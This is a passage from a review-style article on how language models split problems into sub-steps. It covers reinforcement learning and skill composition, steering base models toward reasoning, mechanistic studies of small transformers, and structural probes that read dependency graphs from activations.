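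One kind of problem gives a starting number and asks for the result. For example, starting from 7 and working modulo 11, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. Another kind gives the result and asks for the starting number. A solver can find it by undoing the operations one at a time, or by working forward with an unknown x and solving the equation at the end. Working forward and working backward are two ways to split the same problem into steps, with forward much better suited to the first kind and backward to the second.

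The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five operations. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and a third saw both, assigned at random. Reinforcement learning followed, with reward for the final answer alone. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations:

| Solutions in the examples | Before reward | Reward on 2–5 operations | Reward on 6–9 operations |
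|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained on both methods soon learned which one to use for each kind of problem. Models trained on only one method barely improved on the kind of problem it didn't suit, and none developed the other method. The models also got better at carrying out a method, but only when the rewarded problems were harder than the training examples. For the model trained only on backward solutions, accuracy on problems that ask for the starting number rose from 38.9% to 96.0%.

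This is the clearest example of the selection account, although it comes from a small model and an artificial task. It may also explain why some habits become common under reward. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the problems suit forward reasoning, about 90% of the solutions came to use it. The model had learned to match the method to the problem, but someone who counted only the solutions might conclude that reward had taught it a general preference for working forward.

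### Whether reward can teach a model to combine skills

A model that can compute f and g separately may still fail at f(g(x)), just as it can know two facts and fail to chain them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions on strings of characters once it has learned them individually.

The ability also transferred to a second task, where the model knew the individual skills but had not been rewarded for combining them. Yuan and colleagues report that training on the same data by next-token prediction produced neither result, and they conclude that reward can teach new skills.

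Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with their symbol arithmetic. They linked problems so that each part used the answer to an earlier one, and rewarded the model on chains of three to five parts. Accuracy on the longer chains improved greatly if the earlier examples had included two-part chains. Otherwise it did not improve at all, although the model had practised both kinds of problem separately. The researchers note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding but do not resolve it.

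The way GRPO assigns credit may explain this. If every solution in a group is wrong, each one's reward equals the group average, so every token gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from that problem. With the groups of eight that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would produce a group with a correct solution less than 1% of the time. Reward can therefore teach a combination only if the model sometimes solves a whole combined problem by itself.

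Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned F and G separately, with near-perfect accuracy. Some versions also received 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. Before reinforcement learning, Qu gave each version 64 attempts at each of 150 new combined problems:

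| Model | Combined examples | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Accuracy per attempt, before reward | Accuracy per attempt, after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| | 300 | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 7.3% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| | 300 | 53.3% | 19.2% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
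| | 100 | 63.3% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| | 300 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 98.9% |

Like Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, the two Qwen models learned to combine the operations only after seeing combined examples. Gemma learned without them, as Yuan and colleagues' model did. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, and even that rate seems to have been enough for reinforcement learning to improve on.

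Several differences in design could therefore account for the conflict. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' shortest rewarded chains had three parts, so a model that had never linked two parts had to link three correctly before it received any reward. A first success is easier on a two-function problem such as f(g(x)). They also fine-tuned their model for up to 20 passes over about 2,000 solutions in a fixed format, which may have made it unlikely to try other approaches. The base models differed as well, and the Gemma results show how much that can matter. This explanation fits all three studies, but nobody has tested it by counting early successes in the two original experiments.

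What models learn also depends on which problems are rewarded. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and rewarded models for using each skill separately, but never for solving problems that needed both. The models often exceeded 69% on the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined problems helped with the separate skills more than training on separate skills helped with combined problems. These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, because rewarding only separate skills does not train a model to combine them.

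### Which skills the model needs first

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that need both remembered facts and facts supplied in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's chief editor, and the model would have to remember that person's business partner. All the people were fictional, so the model could not have learned the facts in pretraining. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions from memory and questions from supplied text, then used reinforcement learning on questions that required both.

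Reinforcement learning nearly doubled accuracy on the mixed questions for models that already had both skills. It helped much less for models with only one of the skills and for models that had instead learned from some worked mixed questions, even though the latter started with about the same accuracy. Even with 512 attempts per question, the model trained on both skills solved fewer questions than it did after reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had added something that was very rare before. For a model that had learned directly from mixed questions, the gap closed at about 32 attempts.

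Cheng and colleagues call the two abilities "atomic", but each involved linking two to five facts, with the steps written out. The model had practised linking facts within memory and within the supplied text, so it only had to learn to move between the two. Before it received any reward, it got 24% to 35% of the mixed questions right, depending on how unfamiliar they were. This was a favourable starting point by Qu's criterion.

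This detail also helps explain why Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, seem to recommend the opposite. They used Yuan and colleagues' string functions and started from a model trained on worked solutions that each combined three functions. The model scored 4.8% on new combinations of four functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and the same amount of reinforcement learning on combinations of three raised it to 42.6%.

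Kong and colleagues then removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning. Accuracy on deeper combinations that used those functions largely recovered when the model practised them inside combinations, but not when it practised them alone. Mastering each function separately may not be necessary. Some of Qu's models had learned F separately but had seen G only inside 300 combined examples. Training with reward raised their accuracy on combined problems to between 17% and 40%, although they had previously scored at most 1% when asked to apply G alone.

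Across these studies, a model evidently needs to have encountered each skill somewhere in its training, and practice in passing results from one step to the next matters at least as much. Reward then seems to extend a habit that the model already has in a weak form. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar extension in a transformer that had learned chains of simple symbol replacements. After training with reward for the final answer alone, the transformer solved problems that it had rarely solved before, even when it had been allowed many more attempts.

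However, most of these tasks come already split into steps. The expression f(g(x)) specifies which function comes first, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues label the parts of their problems in order. A model that learns such a task has learned to carry a result from one sub-problem to another, but it has not had to identify the sub-problems itself, as it would for the pens problem or a hard competition question.

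### Making a base model reason by steering it

If reasoning training mostly selects among existing abilities, much of its benefit should be achievable without changing the base model's weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it.

They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. The categories therefore came from the activations, and a language model only named them afterwards. For each category, the researchers then trained a steering vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of sentence.

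The hybrid writes its solution one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the strongest category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at a strength chosen by another small network, and the base model writes the token.

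The base model thus does the writing, while the reasoning model decides when to reason in which way. To measure success, Venhoff and colleagues calculated how much of the difference between the two models the hybrid makes up:

recovered share = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base).

The result depended heavily on how the reasoning model had been trained. Some had learned from reward alone. Others had learned by distillation, which means imitating solutions written by a stronger model. QwQ-32B had learned from worked solutions first and reward afterwards. These are some of the results on MATH-500:

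| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reward | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
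| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reward alone. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but its individual results average 8.5% for the four purely distilled models and 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. The three 32B pairs are the most informative because they share a base model and differ mainly in their training.

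Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, whereas distillation also teaches new methods. Their controls support part of this by showing that both the choice of category and the direction of the vectors mattered. In two of the reward-trained pairs, choosing the category at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

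A full reasoning model works alongside the base model and takes part in every token, so the hybrid does not show that the base model could do all this alone. In the reward-trained pairs, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and the researchers argue that so few interventions cannot convey the answer. This argument is not conclusive, because a few dozen choices among 15 categories could in principle encode a short number many times over, but it is hard to see how these vectors would make the base model write that number. The researchers also acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models might mean only that the vectors failed to capture what distillation had changed.

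### A backtracking direction that only the reasoning model uses

An ability may also be partly present in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues (2025), who found a steering vector for backtracking in the activations of a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector made the distilled reasoning model backtrack more but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model therefore already had a direction related to backtracking, and later training seems to have connected it to the behaviour.

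That agrees with the hybrid's near-total failure on the same kind of Llama pair. If the base model has the direction but not the mechanism that responds to it, pushing its activations won't make it reason like the distilled model. There may also be no simple answer to whether a base model "already has" a habit, because the representation can exist before the behaviour does.

The evidence about subgoal setting is more limited. Base Qwen set subgoals before it received any reward, so reward for answers did not create the habit there. In Countdown, reward made subgoal setting rarer in the primed models. The hybrid results combine all of a model's categories, and the controls randomized the vectors or categories as a group, so they can't show how much of the recovered accuracy came from splitting problems rather than from checking or changing course. A more direct test would switch off only the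 vectors for planning and subgoals, on problems too long to solve by trial and error.

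## Small transformers whose computation has been traced

Nobody outside the companies that train large models knows exactly what text those models learned from, or how many ways of solving a problem that text contains, so researchers also train small transformers from scratch on artificial problems. The program that generates the problems records each one's dependency graph, which shows the researchers which sub-results a correct solution needs. They can keep the test problems out of the training data, so the model can't have memorized their answers. Because these models have only a few layers and attention heads, researchers can sometimes follow a sub-result through the network. However, a clean, repetitive task may teach a mechanism that ordinary text would not.

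### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to write the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children). The prompt lists the links in the tree, then the goal, then the root. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

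A smaller tree shows how it does this. Suppose the links are

1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6, 6→7 and 6→8,

and the goal is 7. The path is 1, 3, 6, 7. As in the star graphs, it is easier to work backwards from the goal, because every node has only one parent, and the network does so:

1. Layer 1 copies the parent in each link to the child's position, so that one position holds the whole link. It also copies the goal, 7, to the position where the model will predict the next node.
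2. Layer 2 finds the link that ends at 7 and copies its parent, 6.
3. Layer 3 finds the link that ends at 6 and copies its parent, 3.
4. Layer 4 reaches 1, where the path currently stands, so the next node to write is 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. The network's six layers let it climb up to five links, since the first layer only prepares the links. It climbs again from the goal for every node it writes. The network finds node 6 before node 3 but writes node 3 first, so its computation and its text are split into the same sub-results in opposite orders.

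To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. It replaces part of the activations with activations from another input for which the hypothesis predicts the same content. If layer 3 really writes the node two links above the goal, its output here should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where node 3 is two links above the goal. The score is

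(scrubbed loss − random loss) ÷ (normal loss − random loss),

where 1 means that the swap did no harm and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. For paths of up to five links, the score stayed close to 1.

For longer paths, the network runs several climbs at once. It uses positions that hold nothing it still needs, such as the commas in the list of links, as working memory for climbs that start from other nodes. If one position holds the piece A→E→B and the last position holds B→C→G, the network can join them at B. When the researchers replaced the contents of these spare positions with activations from another tree, predictions were unaffected for paths of up to four links, barely changed for five-link paths, and got clearly worse for longer ones.

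If the pieces don't meet, the network guesses, with its last two layers favouring children of the current node that have children of their own, because a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. This works fairly well on long paths, since a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches. The network therefore uses an exact method for short paths and a mixture of partial climbs and guesses for long ones, a difference that can't be seen from its 99.7% accuracy alone.

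The analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves upward, although the training prompts listed them in random order. The prompts also use one token for a node when it is a parent and a different token when it is a child, unlike ordinary language.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), by Saparov and colleagues, examines another small transformer that learned a different method for a similar task. It searches networks of one-way links in which a node can have several parents. For every node at once, the transformer keeps a set of the nodes within reach and enlarges these sets at each layer by merging them. The search range can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers, whereas a single climb gains one link per layer. Unlike the previous transformer, this one lets each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

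The training data affected whether the transformer learned to search. Randomly generated networks of links seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead. A model trained on them did poorly when the goal was farther away, while one trained on a mix of distances was nearly perfect. Larger networks of links remained hard to learn, even for transformers that had more parameters or wrote out their steps.

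### Writing the climb down

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to find these tree paths if it writes out the climb from the goal to the root. For the tree above, it writes the links 7–6, 6–3 and 3–1 on the way up, then 1–3, 3–6 and 6–7 on the way down. The climb is a sub-problem that the model must solve before the descent, because the root has two children and only the written climb shows which one leads to the goal.

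The network has two attention heads. The first finds the next link, using the links in the prompt on the way up and the links the model has just written on the way down. The second labels each link the model writes "backward" or "forward". In the prompt, the root's entry has an empty parent slot and the label "forward". When the climb reaches the root, the second head attends to that entry and copies its label, and the descent begins.

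According to the theorem, gradient descent finds this arrangement when all trainable weights start at zero. The number of updates needed to bring the training error down to ε grows roughly as 1/ε^(3/2), or as 1/ε if the task is only to write the climb. The error also approaches zero on unseen trees, including trees of other shapes and sizes. The proof fixes the weights that determine what each head copies and trains only those that determine where it attends. The training solutions also contain both stages with their labels, so the theorem explains how a network can learn a split it has been shown, including when to switch, but not how it could find the split from answers alone.

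Trees also make the climb simpler, because no node has more than one parent. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a related result for networks of links with loops and dead ends. A two-layer transformer can learn to explore such a network by writing out its moves, and to turn back when it gets stuck. One attention head gives a high score to neighbours it has not visited, and another gives a lower score to the node it came from, so it retreats only when nothing new is left. The proof that it can learn this keeps the first layer fixed and uses specially designed training data. They also showed that, with suitable weights, a transformer with k layers can check before each move whether the goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) links, which is 9 links for six layers and 129 for ten. This second result does not establish that training would find those weights.

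### Which quantities a problem needs

Path-finding has a single kind of step. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a task closer to the pens problem. Their program generates word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. It first draws a dependency graph, then describes each relation in a sentence and shuffles the sentences. Some quantities are irrelevant to the question. To keep the arithmetic easy, results wrap around after 22, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

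A 12-layer GPT-2-type model was trained on problems with worked solutions of up to 21 operations. It solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations and 84.3% of problems with 32, which is longer than any in training. The training solutions contained only necessary steps, and the model's own solutions almost never included unnecessary ones. For example, if X is 5, E is X + 3, Y is X + 2 and the question asks for Y, the model computes X and Y and leaves out E. To do this consistently, it has to work out which quantities the answer depends on, although no training text spells out that reasoning.

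To find out when this happens, Ye and colleagues cut the text off at a chosen point, appended the name of a quantity, and trained a probe on the last layer's activations. They kept the network's weights fixed except for a small adjustment to how it encodes its input. Before the first line of the solution, the probe predicted whether a quantity was necessary with 99.6% accuracy for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for problems with 32. Other probes identified which quantities the model had already computed and which it could compute next. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so the probes had not simply learned the task themselves.

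Another probe took the names of two quantities and predicted whether one depended on the other, directly or through intermediate steps. Before the model received the question, the probe was about 99% accurate, compared with 83% for always answering "no". It was almost as accurate for quantities that weren't needed to answer the question. The researchers conclude that the model works out all the dependencies in advance, which is more than its training solutions require.

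The probe does not quite establish that the network had stored the answer before the names were appended. The names pass through all 12 layers, and each layer can attend to the problem, so the network may compute whether A depends on B only when it processes their names. The probe does show that a trained network can compute this in one pass, which is itself a sizeable computation done without written steps. The same objection applies to the probe for necessary quantities, but there the model's behaviour provides separate evidence, since it leaves the unnecessary ones out.

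The model's mistakes support the same reading. When Ye and colleagues generated a problem and then changed the question, the model sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. On the harder problems, the probe had classed between 75% and 84% of these quantities as necessary, so the error was usually readable before the model wrote anything. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the solution would change.

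Depth affected accuracy more than size did. On problems with 32 operations, a narrow 20-layer model scored 87.4%, while a wide 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters scored 27.3%. The researchers caution that a chain of t dependencies does not necessarily require t layers, because one layer may handle several. Within the 20-layer model, early layers held reliable information about quantities close to the question in the dependency graph, and later layers about more distant ones. This resembles how Brinkmann and colleagues' network works backward from the goal.

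All of this planning takes place inside the network and concerns only which steps to take. The models do the arithmetic in the text, one operation at a time, so much of their computation happens through the written steps.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In the tree and word problems, the prompt supplies every fact. Chaining facts from memory poses another difficulty, as the compositionality gap showed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this gap in an eight-layer transformer. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and generated 40,000 facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". The model was trained on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts.

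Kahlo's birth country and Mexico's calling code can stand in for the invented symbols. The model learned in stages. It soon got all its training questions right, apparently by memorizing them whole, because a lens showed the answer forming before there was a clear sign of the bridge entity. Much later, it began to answer new combinations of the chained facts. Later still, it could start from a fact it had only seen alone, provided that the other fact had appeared in chains. It never learned the reverse, even after 3.5 million training steps:

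| Fact for the first hop | Fact for the second hop | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in chains | Seen in chains | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Seen in chains | over 80% | 97% |
| Seen in chains | Seen only alone | almost 0% | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | almost 0% | 84% |

The model completes the first hop by layer 5, where a lens shows the bridge entity, Mexico, at the position of the first relation. The answer begins to emerge in later layers, at the position of the second relation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 activations with those for the same bridge entity from a different fact, such as the birth country of another Mexican painter. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it stopped doing so, first for facts seen in chains and then for facts seen only alone. Each change came at about the time the model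 learned to answer the corresponding new questions. The model had evidently developed a common representation of each bridge entity, whichever fact led to it.

The failure occurs above layer 5. When the model answers "Mexico, calling code" as a single question, its lower layers, where the fact is stored, find +52, and the upper layers only pass it on. In the chained question, Mexico is not available until layer 5, so the upper layers must look up the code themselves. They have learned to do that only for facts that appeared as second hops during training.

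Two kinds of intervention support this explanation. Preventing the second relation from attending to the rest of the chain in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, while the equivalent block barely affected single facts. Training the upper layers directly on the missing facts, with activations as input instead of words, substantially raised accuracy on the failing questions. The looped network achieves the same thing more simply by using one set of layers for both hops. (An appendix gives lower figures for looping, 80% in the second row of the table and 60% in the last, perhaps because the number of layers differed.) The proposed link between looping and multi-hop recall therefore has a tested mechanism, at least on a small scale.

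A competing explanation is that networks don't learn from such training that Mexico as an answer and Mexico as a starting point are the same thing. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts without any two-hop questions, and the models failed to combine the facts. Models could answer two-hop questions when the training also included trivial examples in which the model is given a bridge entity and repeats it. Accuracy was nearly perfect when each starting entity had one possible first relation and fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose to nine.

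But these models may not take two steps. A one-layer model, which adds up the contributions of the input tokens, succeeded in the same way. Training favours simple weights, and the simplest ones that fit all the examples give Kahlo some of Mexico's association with +52, which links the starting entity directly to the answer. GPT-2-style models showed similar patterns and failures. Zhang and colleagues' patching results are harder to explain by such a shortcut, because the answer depended on the activations for the bridge entity. Their model was trained on hundreds of thousands of chained questions and Lin and colleagues' models were trained on none, so each account may be right for the networks it describes.

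### Switching a network from one subgoal to the next

Some problems split into stretches of behaviour, each with its own goal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for such stretches in models that predict actions instead of words. The training data recorded what agents saw and did as they visited coloured locations in a given order, but not their goals. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots with continuously moving joints. They trained a transformer on the grid data and a state-space model, which is a different kind of network, on the robot data.

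A linear probe could read the agent's current subgoal from the grid model's activations, with growing confidence as the agent moved. The researchers then tried to control the behaviour. For each subgoal they trained a controller, a matrix U that changes the activations e in a middle layer to

e + Ue.

With the "blue" controller on, the model produced every movement needed to reach the blue location and avoid the walls. Switching controllers in the right order let the model complete sequences of subgoals that were longer than those it had seen and in new orders.

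These controllers relied on labels that said which subgoal was active. In the next experiment, a second network had to find both the controllers and the times to switch, without labels. At each moment it combines a new controller code z̃ with the previous one:

z_t = β_t × z̃_t + (1 − β_t) × z_(t−1).

When β is 0, the current controller stays on, and when β is 1, a new one takes over. The second network was trained to help predict the agent's actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry. It could see the whole recording, including steps after the current one. Although nothing directly required β to be near 0 or 1, it usually was, and it jumped to 1 when the agent turned to a new subgoal.

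This happened only when the original model's weights stayed fixed. When both networks trained together, the controller usually switched only once, at the beginning. Kobayashi and colleagues infer that training on prediction alone had already organized the first model's activations around subgoals. The comparison supports this inference, but a researcher's ability to steer a network by subgoal does not establish that the network normally selects its own behaviour that way. The controllers' training data also contained more efficient behaviour than the original model's.

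The split helped later learning. On new tasks that rewarded only completing the whole sequence, choosing individual actions at random succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to learn from. Learning to choose among controllers reached a high success rate, because a short series of subgoals is far easier to find by chance than a long series of movements.

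### How far this carries to large models

The small networks show that training on prediction can produce internal decomposition. Interventions confirm that Brinkmann and colleagues' model and Zhang and colleagues' model both compute sub-results that later layers use, though training did not specify where to store them. Much larger networks with far more varied training can very likely do the same. They are also likely to share some general features, such as working on several parts in parallel and storing results at positions with spare capacity. Storing results this way would help explain why filler tokens improve some large models' answers.

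Particular algorithms are much less likely to carry over to large models. Two path-finding tasks produced two different methods, and training on ordinary text favors many more, including guesses that are usually right. Ma and Sojoudi note that large models appear to search approximately and by rules of thumb, unlike the exact searches in their proofs. An artificial task with one correct graph also removes the need to decide what the sub-problems are, which large models face constantly.

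In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two to four facts. The models needed exponentially more data as the number of hops grew, and the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the hops. Training on easier chains first reduced the need for data but did not remove it. Easier examples also help in the star-graph task. The text used to train large models covers some combinations of facts thousands of times and others never, so their ability to chain facts internally should be uneven.

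Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that two-hop reasoning should fail mainly on rare facts and on facts that a model has recently learned from a few documents, because the upper layers have had little training in using them as second hops. That would explain why Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models could chain an invented fact to a natural one, but not two invented facts from separate documents. Looped networks also did well on questions that Zhang and colleagues built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with 79% accuracy when the second fact had appeared only on its own in training. These questions are closer to real knowledge, but the models were still small and trained only for this task.

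Lin and colleagues suggest that large models may have less trouble recognizing an answer as a possible starting point, because ordinary text gives them a lot of practice in repeating and restating names. But when the team fine-tuned existing large models on two-hop facts, correct answers consistently coincided with a direct association between the starting entity and the answer, so these models too may have skipped the bridge entity.

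## Reading problem structure from a model's activations

Brinkmann and colleagues traced every component of a six-layer network. Doing the same in a model with billions of parameters is far harder, so researchers who study such models often start with probes. An ordinary probe could test whether the activations contain the total number of pens. A structural probe tests whether the activations for all five results have the same arrangement as the nodes of the dependency graph.

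### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019) developed the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to look for grammar in ELMo and BERT, two early language models. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was", but the chef was out of food. In a parse tree, a diagram of which word depends on which, "chef" and "was" are one link apart, while "store" and "was" are four apart.

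Hewitt and Manning looked for a single linear map B that turns activations into points with these distances:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j).

Here h_i and h_j are the activations for two words, and d(i, j) is the number of links between them. A second map, B′, does the same for depth, the number of links between a word and the top of the tree:

‖B′h_i‖² ≈ depth(i).

Training adjusts the maps to fit known parse trees without changing the network's weights. Maps that fit the trees existed for both networks but not for simpler baselines.

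For the pens problem, the activations would belong to results instead of words. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, C is one link from each of the other four results, and D and E are also one link apart. Every other pair is two links apart. A perfect map could place the results at these points in four dimensions:

- A: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- B: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- D: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- E: (0, 0, ½, √3/2)

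The squared distance from A to D is 1 + 1 = 2, as it should be, and joining every pair at distance 1 recovers all five links. The depth map then gives the direction of each link, from lower depth to higher. If depth counts the steps on the longest path leading to a result, A and B have depth 0, C has 1, D has 2 and E has 3.

The square in the formula matters because without it, A, B and D would each have to lie at distance 1 from C and at distance 2 from one another, and no arrangement of points allows that. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article about the method, reports that the squared version also worked considerably better in practice.

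### Walks through small trees

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, adapted the method to reasoning. In their main task, the prompt contains a drawing of a binary tree with shuffled node numbers and one or two levels below the root. The model must write the shortest walk from one node to another, or from one node through a second to a third. The researchers gave 1,000 such problems to six models and recorded the activations at the node numbers in each final answer.

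They first reduced each layer's activations to the ten directions along which these varied most. The distance probe then maps the ten to at most five dimensions, using ordinary distance without the square, and the depth probe reads depth along a single direction. The table gives results for the best layer, where the distance error is the mean squared difference from the true distance and the depth correlation would be 1 for a perfect probe:

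| Model | Correct walks | Distance error | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The first three are reasoning models and the others are ordinary chat models. In the 14B reasoning model, the signal peaked around layers 25 to 35. Probes trained on separate parts of the data found similar directions and did better than probes with shuffled labels. Distances were easier to read when the model's answer was correct.

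The researchers also applied the same probes to trees with three or four levels below the root. Predicted distances still correlated strongly with true ones when the model had answered correctly, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a network can represent distance through local relations between nodes, while depth needs a stable reference to the root. But depth was already hard to read in the smaller trees.

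A simpler explanation is that the distance probe partly reads positions in the written answer. Suppose the shortest walk from node 6 to node 3 is 6, 0, 5, 3. Nodes 6 and 3 are three steps apart in the tree and three places apart in the written answer. The two distances match for every pair in a direct walk like this one, and half the problems had direct walks. In a walk with a detour, such as 6, 0, 2, 0, 5, 3, the distances can differ. Nodes 6 and 5 are two steps apart in the tree but four places apart in the answer.

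If the probe reads nodes' positions in the list, that would also explain why distance carried over to deeper trees and depth did not, since a node's place in the list does not give its level. It could also explain the better results on correct answers, because a wrong walk may jump between nodes that aren't neighbours. The shuffled labels don't rule this out, and the paper reports no control for position. The model has also finished solving the problem by the time it writes its final answer, so the probe's results are weak evidence of how it found the walk.

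### Math solutions and the effect of ablation

Dawes and colleagues also tested the two 14B models on GSM8K, with 400 written solutions from each. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step directly depended on, and these judgments formed the graphs used to train the probes. The researchers averaged the activations over each step's tokens. In the reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, so the probes accounted for about 8% and 24% of the variation. The chat model's figures were similar, at 0.26 and 0.52.

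To find out whether the models use these directions, the researchers ablated them while the model solved the problems again. This table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on problems that the model had originally solved:

| Ablated directions | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same number as for distance | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
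| Both | 4.40 | 39.02 |

For the reasoning model, removing the distance directions did only slightly more damage than removing random ones. The model originally solved 91% of the problems, or about 364. It solved about 20 fewer with the distance directions removed and about 10 fewer with random directions removed. Removing both distance and depth did less damage than removing distance alone, which suggests that chance accounts for much of these differences.

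The chat model's losses are too large for that. Dawes and colleagues attribute them to fragility, not to a stronger representation of hierarchy. The chat model was less accurate to begin with, suffered more from random ablation, and wrote shorter solutions in which a step more often depended on the one just before it.

Random directions are also a weak comparison. A few of them, out of the thousands in a large model, normally contain very little of the variation in its activations, whereas H-probes start from the directions with the most. In a stricter comparison on the tree task, ablating the probe's six directions reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the six directions along which activations varied most during the reasoning text. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the probe's directions, but possibly because they carry a lot of information of every kind.

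Results on HiBench, a set of hierarchical tasks, were mixed. On questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, the reasoning model kept 52% of its correct answers after the probe's directions were ablated, compared with 73% after random ablation. But it also corrected more of its earlier mistakes, so overall accuracy stayed at 40.24%.

### Reading the graph before the solution

*LLMs Think with DAGs* introduces Reasoning DAG Probing, a method in which positions in a written answer are less of a problem because the model never receives a complete solution. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a graph whose arrows never form a loop, such as a dependency graph. The model receives the problem followed by one statement from its solution, and the probe reads the activations averaged over that statement. In the pens example, the input might be the problem followed by "There are 54 pens in all".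 The researchers repeat this for each statement.

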